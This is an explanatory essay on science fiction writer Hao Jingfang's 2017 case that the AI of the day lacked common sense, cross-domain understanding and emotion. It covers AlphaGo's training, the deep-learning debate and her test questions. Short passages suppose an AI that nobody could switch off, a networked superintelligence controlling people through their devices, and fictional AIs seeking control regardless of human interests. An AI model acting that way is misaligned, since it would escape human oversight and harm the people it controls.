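# Hao Jingfang on what artificial intelligence cannot do

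## AlphaGo and the dispute over deep learning, 2016–2017

Hao Jingfang (郝景芳, born in Tianjin in 1984) is a Chinese science fiction writer and economics researcher. She studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then, as Science and Technology Daily (2016) reported, moved to its school of economics and management for a doctorate. After finishing it in 2013, she became a researcher at the China Development Research Foundation. Her story "Folding Beijing", in which three social classes take turns living on the same ground in a 48-hour cycle, won the 2016 Hugo Award for Best Novelette, one of science fiction's main prizes. In *Virtually brilliant side of sci-fi*, Liu (2018) traced the idea to the suburban housing where Hao then lived, whose residents led very different lives from people downtown.

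Hao turned to artificial intelligence in 2017. In a public lecture that November, and in the essays of a book published the same month, she argued that the AI of the day lacked common sense, emotion, self-awareness, abstraction (forming a general rule from a few cases) and the ability to combine knowledge from separate fields. She thought more computing power alone would not supply these, but she expected AI to overcome the obstacles one day. Her claim was therefore about the methods of the time, whose capabilities researchers were already debating.

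The book is 人之彼岸, roughly "the far shore of humanity". CITIC Press published it in Beijing on 20 November 2017, according to the main entry on Goodreads' *人之彼岸* page, although another entry there gives 30 November. The literary agency Andrew Nurnberg Associates says on its *Mirror of Man* page that two essays introduce the themes of six short stories. One essay is about how soon "super AI" might arrive, and the other is about how people should learn in a world with AI. In one story, as Goodreads summarises it, a dying woman comes home from hospital miraculously cured and her son begins to doubt that she is his mother. In another, an attacker stabs an AI engineer when only the household AI that the engineer invented is present.

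### How AlphaGo chose a move

Much of this dispute began with the board game Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19×19 grid and compete for territory. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explained how AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, got around this. It used deep learning, which means training many-layered artificial neural networks to find patterns in data. One network narrowed the choice of moves, and another judged a position without playing it out to the end.

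The team trained the first, the policy network, on 30 million positions from an online Go server. Given a board, it outputs a probability for every legal move, and its top choice matched the human expert's move in 57% of positions it had not seen before. The team then trained a copy of this network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted it toward the moves that led to wins. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Its games against itself then supplied the data for the value network, which takes a position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win.

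During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game. Each simulation starts at the current board and, at each position, follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. A move with a high P is therefore tried early, but its bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search eventually keeps choosing it only if its results are good. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program scores it twice, with the value network (v) and by playing fast, semi-random moves to the end of the game (z). It mixes the two scores as (1 − λ)v + λz, and an equal mix worked best. The program then updates Q and N for every move along the path. When the search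 ends, AlphaGo plays the most visited move.

AlphaGo at this stage still relied on human play. Its search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the one trained by self-play, even though the latter was stronger. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

AlphaGo used human expertise differently from an expert system. Expert systems were the great commercial hope of AI in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this disease". Nobody wrote a rule telling AlphaGo when to invade a corner. In *To Find The Boundary of Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2016) described a change from programming instructions to setting a goal and letting the network search for the best solution. The magazine 數理人文, which ran an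 interview with the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum in its AlphaGo issue, observed that people generally see the two approaches as opposite interpretations of intelligence. An expert system can hold only what experts can put into words. A deep network avoids that limit but depends on its training data, and most of the later criticism starts from this dependence.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in a match held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) recounts that Lee won the fourth game after his brilliant move 78 led AlphaGo to make a mistake. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world number one, Ke Jie, in all three of their games in Wuzhen, China (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is retiring*). Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the Wuzhen match event would be the program's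 last.

### AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October 2017, a month before Hao's book appeared, DeepMind presented a version of AlphaGo that had trained on no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that, unlike earlier versions, the program began with random play, received only the stones on the board as input, used a single network for both jobs, and did not use the fast playouts.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, sets out the full training loop, which is quite simple. The network takes a position and outputs move probabilities p and a forecast v of the winner. A tree search uses both to look ahead, and its visit counts yield a second set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p. The program uses this search to play whole games against itself and records each winner, z. Training then pulls p toward π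 and v toward z by minimising (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human expert moves. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within the first day of training. Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners meet almost at once, only late in training, so it had not simply learned the game as humans do, only faster.

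Quanta Magazine (2017) concluded that the breakthrough "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become", namely dependence on human knowledge. That seems right for Go, but the rules of Go let a computer generate endless perfect practice, and every game has a clear winner. Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply the method to other "structured problems" such as protein folding, a narrower ambition than Quanta's sentence suggests.

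### What the victories proved

Soon after the Seoul match, the computer scientist Gu Xianfeng, of Stony Brook University in New York, took the boldest position in the Chinese debate. In *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives"), published in the journal 科技导报, Gu (2016) argued that deep learning was already close to the singularity or past it. He defined the singularity as the moment when a computer can design a better computer, or a program can produce a program stronger than itself. This is more specific than the usual meaning, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence in general. He reasoned that a neural network changes itself as it absorbs knowledge, so on this definition AlphaGo was a new species that could go on evolving.

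The conclusion here depends mostly on the definition. Training changes the numbers inside a network but not the training method, which its designers wrote, and Gu conceded that the basic learning mechanism had improved little. The AlphaGo Zero experiments later measured the designers' contribution. When the designers switched to a newer type of network, the program gained more than 600 points of Elo rating, and when they merged its two networks into one, it gained around 600 more. A 200-point lead on this scale means a 75% chance of winning.

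Critics of deep learning raised a different objection, that these systems needed a lot of experience to learn very little. In *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), a list of ten limits published that January, the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus gave the example of a "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads that definition knows immediately whether they have one. Deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

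Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, had made a similar complaint in Chinese in the autumn of 2017. Zhu described the dominant approach as "big data for small tasks" and wanted the reverse. His model for AI was a wild crow filmed in Japan. The crow could not crack a nut, so it dropped it on a road for cars to crush. Traffic made it dangerous to retrieve the food, so the crow moved to a wire above a pedestrian crossing, waited for the lights to stop the cars, and walked out to eat. Nobody had given the crow labelled examples, and one bad error would have killed it. Zhu compared chatbots to parrots, which repeat words without connecting them to anything in the world. He argued that AI lacked, above all, physical and social common sense.

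Zhu granted the obvious objection that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years preparing the crow, and that this might itself count as training on a great deal of data. If an animal's head start is the product of a long search, the question is whether engineers have to build an equivalent into machines or more training could produce it.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, had tried to describe what the head start consists of. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid (intuitive physics), and they treat other people as having goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). People also build causal models that explain what they see, make new ideas by combining old parts, and use earlier learning to learn the next thing faster. Deep networks of the time mostly recognised patterns, which is enough to predict but often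 not enough to explain. But Lake and colleagues expected future networks to look very different and thought these might acquire intuitive physics, causal reasoning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants.

One reply came in a 2017 commentary, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*. It cited studies of networks that learn about objects, relations and physics, and of networks that learn how to learn. Lake had listed both abilities as missing ingredients, but researchers were already producing early forms of them through training. AlphaGo Zero partly supported this side. It learned without human examples but needed 4.9 million games, which would take a person about 560 years at one game an hour without sleep.

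Another dispute was whether the networks had formed concepts at all. Gu thought it settled that they had, because a network could extract a painter's style from one picture and apply it to another, and Google's network had developed its own concept of "cat" from unlabelled images. Marcus pointed to failures when researchers changed a task slightly. Observers of an earlier DeepMind system had credited it with realising, in the brick-breaking video game Breakout, that the best plan is to dig a tunnel through the wall. A more advanced successor failed when another team moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall mid-screen. In a test of reading comprehension, adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75% to 36%. These results do not quite contradict Gu's examples, since a network can form an internal category that works well on familiar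 material but fails on slightly different material. But they count against calling that category a concept in the human sense, and they make I.Q.-style comparisons with people based on a single game look weak.

*Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, repeated more of the criticisms on Marcus's list: the networks were opaque, made poor use of prior knowledge, and could not distinguish causation from correlation. Marcus wanted to supplement deep learning with other techniques, including symbol manipulation, rather than abandon it. Its advocates did not always make extravagant claims, either. Marcus quotes Andrew Ng, one of the best known, as suggesting that AI could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than one second of thought.

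Cai and Xue made a more far-reaching, philosophical objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, a 2016 paper from China. They divided human cognition into five levels (nerves, psychology, language, thinking and culture) and found machines behind on all of them. They saw no essential difference between AlphaGo's victory and the arrival of robots on assembly lines. Some of their evidence was empirical. A Chinese speaker knows that one can "eat the cafeteria", meaning eat a meal there, but cannot "eat the playground", and such distinctions were extremely hard for computers of the time.

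Cai and Xue's main argument, however, was the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. Questions come in through a slot, and the person follows the rules to produce correct answers. People outside would think someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle argued that a computer also only follows a program, so it doesn't understand either, however good its answers are. Cai and Xue concluded that digital computers will never acquire human intelligence.

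The cafeteria example and the Chinese Room are hard to combine as evidence, because better software could overturn the first but not the second, which assumes perfect performance from the start. Gu answered that people have never understood what "understanding" is. If learning to ski amounts to changes in the connections between neurons, Gu asked, how does it differ in essence from machine learning? Physicists express truths about nature in equations and a network stores them in weights, and for Gu the difference hardly matters if both work. This reply does not answer Searle's question about inner understanding, but it explains why engineers felt free to ignore the question.

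### The Boao roundtable, March 2017

On the evening of 25 March 2017, Hao took part in a roundtable on AI in 2045 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. The official summary, Boao Forum for Asia's *2045 请回答* (2017), records a disagreement about data much like the one among researchers. Shan Shiguang, who worked on face recognition at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that a machine could learn hundreds or thousands of driving behaviours so long as someone could sample the experience, but that accidents, anomalies and breakdowns were the hard part because data on them is difficult to collect. Ben Goertzel, chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, said that in thirty years AI would probably be able to learn from a small sample and even foresee problems that had never occurred.

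Wang Xiaochuan, head of the search company Sogou, proposed using writing, a novelist's trade, to test for strong AI. He said an AI that could express thought in writing would basically qualify, because writing requires an understanding of the world and of life. He considered this far harder than the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, and doubted that AI would manage it within thirty years. He also thought it was technically impossible for machines to have feelings and self-awareness, whereas Goertzel thought a machine could have human-like consciousness, perhaps with some kind of quantum computer.

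Hao said that future AI would inevitably be networked rather than consist of separate individuals. Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might become widespread, and by then people might have brain chips and direct interfaces to machines. Such an AI could control people more easily because it could control all their devices, and in that sense, she said, it really could threaten humanity. A year earlier, Gu had imagined something similar, an AlphaGo that spread through a distributed network like Bitcoin and that nobody could switch off.

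The forum's summary also lists, among the evening's "main views", that AI is unlikely to gain self-awareness or emotion, but does not attribute this view to anyone. Wang's remarks are consistent with it, Goertzel's contradict it, and those recorded under Hao's name do not address the question.

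## Abstraction, common sense and cross-domain understanding: Hao's case in 2017

In November 2017, Hao gave a lecture at the Tencent WE Summit in Beijing about what the AI of the day could not do. According to Hayadan's *The three questions that artificial intelligence will not be able to answer*, an article on an Israeli science news site, she described a conversation with a manager who was investing heavily in AI and wanted to know whether the systems could pass the Turing test. When she asked which algorithms they used, the manager named deep learning, reinforcement learning and learning from big data. Hao answered that three small questions would be enough to make the systems fail.

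The questions were which Chinese dishes would be affected if Columbus had not discovered the New World, how to reply to a girl who says she did not expect it to be so cold today, and whether to study English or programming next year, and why. Hao told the audience that everyone can understand these questions but machines cannot, "at least now". The article's headline makes her sound more pessimistic than she was.

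Hao's book includes an essay on superintelligence, 离超级人工智能到来还有多远, whose title Huang (2024) translates as "How Long until Super Artificial Intelligence Appears" in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, a doctoral thesis on Chinese and English-language science fiction. In the book's two essays, Hao explains the technology behind AI and asks whether it will destroy humanity and how much human labour it will replace. The passages Huang quotes from the superintelligence essay are about emotion and the belief that data records can represent everything about a person. Hao set out the Columbus question and the claim about computing power in the lecture.

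### The Columbus question

Hao expected people to find this question easy. Columbus and the colonists who followed him brought pumpkins, maize, potatoes, sweet potatoes, peanuts and chillies to the Old World, and without chillies, she said, nobody could cook Sichuan food. She called this the simple logic of everyday life. For a machine, however, it was a cross-disciplinary problem that involved history, daily experience and the connections between foods. A few familiar dishes show how the history leads to the kitchen:

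| Crop from the Americas | Chinese dish | What the dish would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chilli | Mapo tofu | The chilli bean paste that makes it hot and red |
| Peanut | Kung pao chicken | The nuts (and, without chillies, most of the heat) |
| Potato | Stir-fried potato shreds | The main ingredient |
| Sweet potato | Hot and sour noodles | The starch in the noodles |
| Maize | Wotou, a steamed bun from northern China | The maize flour |

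If someone had already listed every dish's ingredients and every ingredient's place of origin, a computer from the 1980s could have found the affected dishes by matching the two lists and picking out the dishes with an ingredient from the Americas. The difficult part is working out which lists to match. The question does not mention ingredients, crops or ships, so whoever answers it needs the cross-domain understanding Hao had in mind to see that a question about an explorer is really about plants.

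Common sense links facts to one another. For example, a plant that grows only on the far side of an ocean cannot be cooked in Chengdu unless somebody brings it or its seeds across. A dish of potato shreds is still the same dish without its garnish, but not without the potato. People seldom write such things down because everyone already knows them, which made them hard to collect for an expert system and easy to miss in training examples.

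The question is also ambiguous. A Portuguese fleet on its way to India reached Brazil in 1500, so if Columbus had stayed at home, chillies would probably have arrived a few years late and Sichuan cooking would be much the same. Almost nobody answers this way, because listeners understand that Hao means a world in which the crops never crossed the ocean. The word "pepper", which Hayadan uses for the chilli, could mislead a system that matched words, because it is also used for black pepper, which comes from southern Asia, and Sichuan pepper, which comes from China. In Chinese, the names of all three plants share the character 椒.

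Hao's own answer was too strong, since people in Sichuan cooked for many centuries before the chilli arrived, and tea-smoked duck does not need it. But most everyday knowledge consists of generalisations that are roughly true, and a person can use "Sichuan food is spicy" without first checking for exceptions.

In Hayadan's account, Hao gives no separate example of missing abstraction, but the Columbus question also involves abstraction. Someone who has understood the answer can form a general rule from that single case (take away a cause, then follow the consequences) and use it to say what Italian cooking would be like without the tomato.

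### From AlphaGo to a general claim

The manager was not convinced, pointing out that AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo within three days and suggesting that such a system might learn anything quickly. Hao replied that AlphaGo, unlike an expert system, could learn a game for itself, but could handle only unambiguous information in a defined professional field. The manager asked whether more computing power would close the gap, and Hao said it would not do so by itself.

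Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The AI of 2017 can handle only unambiguous information within one defined field.
2. Everyday questions are often ambiguous and often draw on several fields.
3. More computing power makes a system stronger within its field but does not widen the field or help it with ambiguity.
4. Therefore a machine that can answer everyday questions will need a different kind of algorithm.

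Step 1 accurately describes AlphaGo, since every point on a Go board is black, white or empty, and the rules determine which moves are legal. It doesn't describe deep learning as a whole. Deep networks were already handling some kinds of unclear information, such as recordings with noise and slurred words, and photographs of objects at odd angles or in bad light. Even Marcus, who wanted to show the method's limits, began by acknowledging considerable progress in recognising speech and images.

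Translation programs were a harder case. One reader who commented on Hayadan's article remembered a western whose translated subtitles had a character running as if he had seen an air-to-air missile. The original word was evidently "sidewinder", the name of both an American missile and a venomous desert snake. The program chose the wrong meaning because the right choice depended on knowing what people are likely to meet in a western. Another reader replied that translation by neural networks was already becoming more natural. The example still supports a more precise version of Hao's premise, that the systems could take in ambiguous material but were unreliable when they needed knowledge from elsewhere to resolve it.

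The words "one defined field" need a similar correction. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep learning models as big parametric curves fitted to data. A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ to make the total error, Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), small over a set of examples, where yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ and L measures how far off the network's answer is. Nothing in this formula requires the examples to come from one field, and AlphaGo was narrow because its examples were all Go positions.

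However, networks tended to stay specialists for a practical reason. The commenter who remembered the western also pointed out that a network trained to recognise cats will stop recognising them if engineers then train it on fish. The fish examples change the same θ that the cat examples had set. Training on both together largely avoids this, but engineers must then know in advance which subjects the network will need. A person, by contrast, can read about Columbus at school, learn to cook ten years later and still connect the two.

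The formula also suggests a limit that Hao did not name. It favors a function that fits the examples well but does not directly control what the function does far from them, and the textbook accordingly lists difficulty adapting to novelty among deep learning's main weaknesses. This difficulty is a better general version of Hao's premise than narrowness. Using it also changes what the Columbus question tests, because the question might not be very novel to a network fitted to plenty of writing about both crops and cooking.

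### Understanding or stored knowledge

Another reader who commented on Hayadan's article made the sharpest objection to the Columbus question. The reader divided all questions into those with a correct answer, which call for knowledge and calculation, and those without one, which call for preference. The Columbus question clearly belongs to the first group. A machine that did not know the answer could say it was unfamiliar with Chinese food, study the subject for a few seconds and return with a fuller answer than Hao's.

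The objection is correct that the question has a factual answer and that a machine might simply look it up. If a food writer has published an article on Sichuan cooking before the chilli, a search engine can find it without combining anything. But "study the subject" leaves out most of the problem, because the machine would first have to work out that the relevant subjects were crop origins and recipes. Whether a machine could do that was the point in dispute in 2017.

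At Boao in March, another panellist, Chen Gang, co-founder of the travel site Mafengwo, imagined that in thirty years people would have an external brain in the cloud. According to the Boao Forum for Asia, he said it would store knowledge from every field and fetch it on request. Such a device could hold the history of the chilli and the recipe for mapo tofu for years without connecting them. Hao's question is about making that connection, though a single correct answer cannot show whether a machine has made it or found it ready-made.

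A fairer test would vary the question. One could ask which Chinese dishes would survive if the peanut had arrived but the chilli had not, or what Mexican cooks would lack if no ship had brought pigs, cattle and wheat to the Americas. A system that could trace causes would do reasonably well even where nobody had written the answer down, while one that had only memorised an answer about Sichuan would fail on most of these questions. The Breakout failures on Marcus's list were informative for the same reason, because a small change to the game showed how little of the program's skill carried over.

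Whether a machine could learn to trace such causes from text alone is also disputed. *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models actually get right?"; Yuan 袁, 2025) argues that it can. Yuan considers language models, which learn by repeatedly predicting the next word, less like Searle's Chinese Room than like the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of real things. A language model is trained only on descriptions, but Yuan argues that enough of them let it reconstruct an approximate model of the world. For example, Yuan says it can learn from sentences containing the words "table" and "hungry" how people deal with objects and sensations it has never encountered.

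If Yuan is right, recipes, histories and restaurant reviews together contain most of what is needed to answer the Columbus question, including many of the links that people think too obvious to state. That would count against Hao's view that finding patterns in data could not answer the question. It would not show how a model reached any particular answer, so the varied questions would still be needed.

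The Turing test is an odd setting for the Columbus question, which tests general competence better than it tests whether a machine can pass for a person. Many people don't know that potatoes came from the Americas, so a machine that answered "I never paid attention in history" would sound human. A complete list of affected dishes, given in half a second, would be much more suspicious.

### Computing power, data and algorithms

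Taken literally, Hao's claim about computing power is hard to deny. With a thousand times more hardware, AlphaGo could have examined more continuations before each move, but its only input would still have been stones on a board, so it could not have learned anything about potatoes. The AlphaGo Zero experiments also supported her emphasis on algorithms, since changes to the network's design had produced large gains in strength. But those gains were all in Go, so they provide little evidence about whether a better design would let a system use knowledge from one field in another.

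The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. A system's abilities depend on its data as well as its algorithm and computing power. Hao's premises imply that more computing power alone would not be enough, but they leave open whether the same sort of network, trained on text from every field at once, could begin to answer questions that cross between fields. This approach would also need far more computing power, but it would change the training data too. Language models later took roughly this route.

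Hao's conclusion was a risky prediction if a "different algorithm" means a departure from deep learning, and her premises do not establish it. She was predicting little more than continued research if any new neural network design counts. Hayadan's wording, a call for different thinking in the development of algorithms, fits either reading.

In Hayadan's translation of the lecture, Hao says that AlphaGo can handle only unambiguous information because it runs algorithms. But all software runs algorithms, so if this were the reason, a new algorithm would not help and her conclusion would not hold. The translation is rough and may omit a qualifying word. The argument makes sense only if Hao meant the algorithms of the time, and her remark that AI would one day overcome these obstacles supports that reading.

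### What Hao added to the researchers' criticisms

Hao's complaint resembles those of Zhu, Lake and Marcus, but their main examples concerned how much experience a machine needs, while hers concerned how widely it can use what it has already learned. In their examples, a crow solves its problem without labelled examples, and a person learns what a "schmister" is from one sentence. A machine could meet either demand without meeting the other. A program that mastered Go from ten games would still have learned nothing about food. A program trained on a whole library might answer the Columbus question, but only after reading more than any person could in a thousand lifetimes. Goertzel's prediction at Boao about small samples addressed the researchers' complaint more than Hao's.

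Marcus was more specific about the remedy, naming symbol manipulation. Matching dishes to crops shows the appeal of this approach, because explicit facts and rules make the final step trivial and let anyone check it. They do not help much with deciding which facts matter, which is the hard part of the Columbus question. Hao named no technique in the lecture, so engineers could not do much with her proposal, but it also depended less on the success of any one research programme.

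Her contribution was mostly the test itself. It needs no laboratory, anyone can easily invent new versions, and it addresses a belief that was more common among investors and managers than among researchers, that faster chips would solve the remaining problems. In the preface to the book, which Huang quotes, Hao wrote that she was interested in AI because she was interested in humans, and that understanding one helps us understand the other. A question that people answer easily and machines cannot answer at all helps us notice how much the human answer contains.

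Hao gave no date for when AI would overcome these obstacles. Her stories, which Huang describes as running roughly from the near future to the distant one, suggest which obstacles she expected it to overcome first. In "The Problem of Love", superintelligent AIs exchange data in quantities and combinations that humans cannot grasp, and in "Humanity's Island", a network called Zeus governs an entire society. Neither would have much trouble with the example of Columbus and the chilli. These stories are not forecasts, but in them Hao seems to have treated breadth of knowledge as something engineers would eventually achieve, while still giving her most advanced machines no emotions.

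## Emotion, self-awareness and the work left to people

In the second question of Hao's lecture, a girl says she did not expect it to be so cold today. A machine that replied with the weather forecast would miss her point. Hayadan reports that Hao thought the girl might want a hug, and that a good friend should put something warm on her and hug her. If the speaker is your boss, though, the same response might get you slapped, because she may mean that you should have warmed the room before she arrived.

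The words are the same in both cases, so the listener has to find the difference in the speaker and the situation. Hao described this as reading people, and psychologists call it theory of mind. It requires tracking what someone believes as well as noticing their mood. Suppose the boiler broke at dawn, and the employee knows this but the boss does not. A good reply tells her about the boiler, and to think of that reply, the employee must keep what happened separate from what the boss believes happened.

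Hao did not say how a machine might do this. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a guess in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea:

P(meaning | words, situation) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely each meaning was before the woman spoke. The term before it is how likely someone with that meaning would be to choose those words. With some invented numbers, the same sentence leads to very different guesses:

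| Possible meaning | Chance of choosing these words | Friend at a bus stop, before → after | Boss in a cold office, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants comfort | 50% | 30% → 48% | 2% → 3% |
| She is making conversation | 20% | 60% → 39% | 38% → 23% |
| She is complaining about you | 40% | 10% → 13% | 60% → 74% |

The best reply also depends on how bad a mistake would be. A 48% chance that a friend wants comfort may justify a hug, but the same chance wouldn't justify hugging a boss. Neither a machine nor a person can work any of this out from the sentence alone, which is why Hao answered that it depends.

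### Four claims in one argument

Hao's third question, whether to study English or programming next year, has no single correct answer either. She said that people see advertisements all day but decide for themselves what to filter out, and that they choose a subject based on who they are and what they want. AlphaGo never says it would rather see a film when it is told to play Go. It does not know that it is AlphaGo, that it is playing or that it is beating the best professionals, and winning does not make it happy. Hao concluded that the difference between artificial and human intelligence is the ability to make decisions about oneself.

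Her two questions involve four separate claims: that machines cannot read emotions, cannot have them, cannot represent themselves and cannot choose their own goals. It is possible to have one of these abilities without another. A con artist can read a victim's loneliness without sharing it. A newborn baby feels distress but probably has no idea of itself as a person, while a phone displays its own model number and battery level but has no goals of its own.

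### Reading emotion and having it

Behavioural tests could almost completely settle whether a machine can read emotions. An examiner could give it hundreds of short scenes, change one detail at a time, such as the speaker's rank or the state of the boiler, and compare its interpretations with what the speakers said they meant. AlphaGo would fail this test, but that is little evidence that a network trained on conversations would fail too.

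Two readers of Hayadan's article argued over a similar case. A guide in the Amazon points at a passing tapir and says "galagai". The word might mean tapir, animal or food, or it might be that tapir's name. One reader thought people guess correctly because of an inborn mechanism that nobody yet understood well enough to build. The other thought people rely on learned patterns, since someone who points at a dog and says "Rexy" is probably telling you its name. If the second reader is right, a machine might learn the skill from enough examples.

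A machine might pass a test of behaviour without understanding anybody, as in Searle's Chinese Room. This is the strongest objection to such tests, but Hao's question is only whether a machine can give a suitable reply.

Whether a machine could have emotions is much harder to test. In Huang's translation of the essay on superintelligence, Hao argued that human emotions are biochemical and that hormones affect them. A machine made purely of electronic information might therefore have difficulty responding similarly.

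Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, would reject this inference. On their view, fear is whatever state results from danger and then sharpens attention, prepares the body to flee and leaves a lasting memory. Silicon could therefore support fear as well as cells do, if its parts affected one another in the right way. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation. Wang and Ma use functionalism and multiple realisation in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* to argue that AI could have features of consciousness.

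Hao heard a simpler version of the argument from Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, in an online dialogue on 17 November 2017. According to Li (2017), in *听刘慈欣郝景芳畅想AI时代*, Liu argued that creativity and emotional intelligence are activities of the brain, which follows the same natural laws as everything else, so in the distant future AI could copy almost everything now unique to humans.

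This conclusion is a little hasty. Digestion also follows natural laws, but a computer simulation of a stomach does not digest anything. In a passage Huang quotes, Searle made a similar point about sight, arguing that a computer can model how light on the retina leads to a visual experience, but the model is not itself an experience. A simulated addition, however, is an addition. The dispute is over whether emotion is more like digestion and sight or more like addition.

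Hormones do not settle whether a machine could have emotions. A hormone is a slow signal that reaches many parts of the brain at once, and a program could contain a variable with the same function. Hao's argument works only if the chemistry matters apart from its function, which functionalists deny. Lu Bai, a Tsinghua professor who sat on the Boao panel with Hao, said that stimulating part of a brain circuit can produce or suppress an emotion, according to the Boao Forum for Asia. This fits the functionalist view, but it also fits Hao's, because living circuits use chemicals too.

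Both sides can agree with Hao that AlphaGo does not enjoy winning. The nearest thing it has to pleasure is probably its value network's estimate that it will win, which only helps it choose a move. A person's joy lifts their mood, makes them want to tell someone and changes how they remember the day.

Behaviour alone cannot show that a machine has feelings. The best case for the opposite view comes from a character in Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", which Huang compares with Hao's fiction. She defends a robot by saying that she does not know what it feels inside, but does not know what other people feel inside either, so similar reactions should be enough. However, we also credit other people with feelings because they have bodies and brains like ours, and a machine trained to imitate human reactions will produce them whether or not it feels anything.

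### Representing oneself and choosing goals

The claim that machines cannot represent themselves is probably the weakest of the four. AlphaGo kept track of which colour it was playing, but nothing in it stood for the program, the match or the opponent. Its designers could easily have added a label with its name, but that would prove very little. A better test would be whether a machine can predict something about itself that it could not have copied, such as which positions it is likely to misjudge. If its predictions were accurate, it would have a working model of itself.

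One could object that such a model only keeps track of information, without anyone being aware of it. This may be true, but then the claim about self-knowledge becomes another claim about inner experience, which we cannot settle by observing behaviour.

Hao's conclusion depends most on the claim about goals. A single refusal would be poor evidence of goals, because a programmer could make a Go program demand a film before every tenth game, and that wouldn't show that the program likes films. Preferences that last, are consistent with each other and change for good reasons would be more convincing. For example, a student might choose English because she wants to work abroad, then switch to programming when she learns that the job she wants requires it.

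But human goals also have outside sources. Another reader of Hayadan's article said that a machine asked to choose would follow the character its manufacturer had given it, or pick at random if it had no preference, and that people often do the same. Genes, parents and those advertisements all influence what a student wants, so people cannot choose their goals free of outside influence either. If choosing one's own goals only means weighing desires one already has, a machine might manage it. AlphaGo's designers gave it a single goal because they wanted a Go program, so its lack of other interests does not show that a machine could never have any.

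In Hao's "Humanity's Island", the governing network Zeus makes a version of this objection when it tells a spaceship captain that free will is a misconception and that a decision is very often just the most probable of several outcomes. The captain disagrees and takes part of humanity to an island beyond Zeus's reach.

The stories also separate two abilities that the lecture joined, having goals and having emotions. Huang finds that Hao's fictional AIs pursue their own purposes without regard for human interests, whereas Asimov's robots keep to human values. Zeus wants an efficient and fully controllable world. The most advanced AIs in "The Problem of Love" want only data from people, to improve themselves. Yet none of these machines has emotions. Chen Da, the robot butler in the same story, dismisses emotions as primitive reflexes that disturb reasoning. One night the family's daughter,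 who has treated Chen Da as her closest companion, sees the robot open its chest and take out batteries from where a heart should be. Judging by the stories, Hao expected machines to acquire goals long before feelings.

In "Immortality Hospital", the dying woman who seems to come home cured is a clone whose brain matured under the guidance of a computer chip. Her son, Qian Rui, notices that she seems cold, but he turns out to be a clone too, and his feelings are strong enough to drive the whole plot. The story suggests that emotional warmth is an unreliable way to tell who is human. It does not contradict the essay's argument about hormones, because both clones have biological brains.

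### Which work machines take

Hao also studied AI as an economist. In 2017 the China Development Research Foundation, where she worked, began a project on how AI would affect labour and employment. That June, in *Education must foster creativity*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Hao (2017) predicted that AI would increasingly take over repeatable work and that new jobs would demand much more creative thinking.

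The foundation's report, which Hao co-wrote, described how far automation had gone in manufacturing, and China Money Network's 2018 interview *Hao Jingfang* gives some of its examples. The city of Dongguan cut 250,000 jobs, about 5% of its registered labour force, in a three-year campaign to replace workers with robots. A Hangzhou company that had needed 200 to 300 people on each production line ten years earlier now needed 11 to 13. Hao expected many factories to replace at least two thirds of their workers within several years. She still thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, some of them in e-commerce.

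A net gain in jobs would not help a factory worker who could not do the new ones. Hao wanted the government to retrain people in repetitive work, for example as nurses for the elderly. She had also said on television that AI would take people's jobs while AI workers and other creative people might gain much more, according to CGTN's *Chinese sci-fi authors can rival Western writers*.

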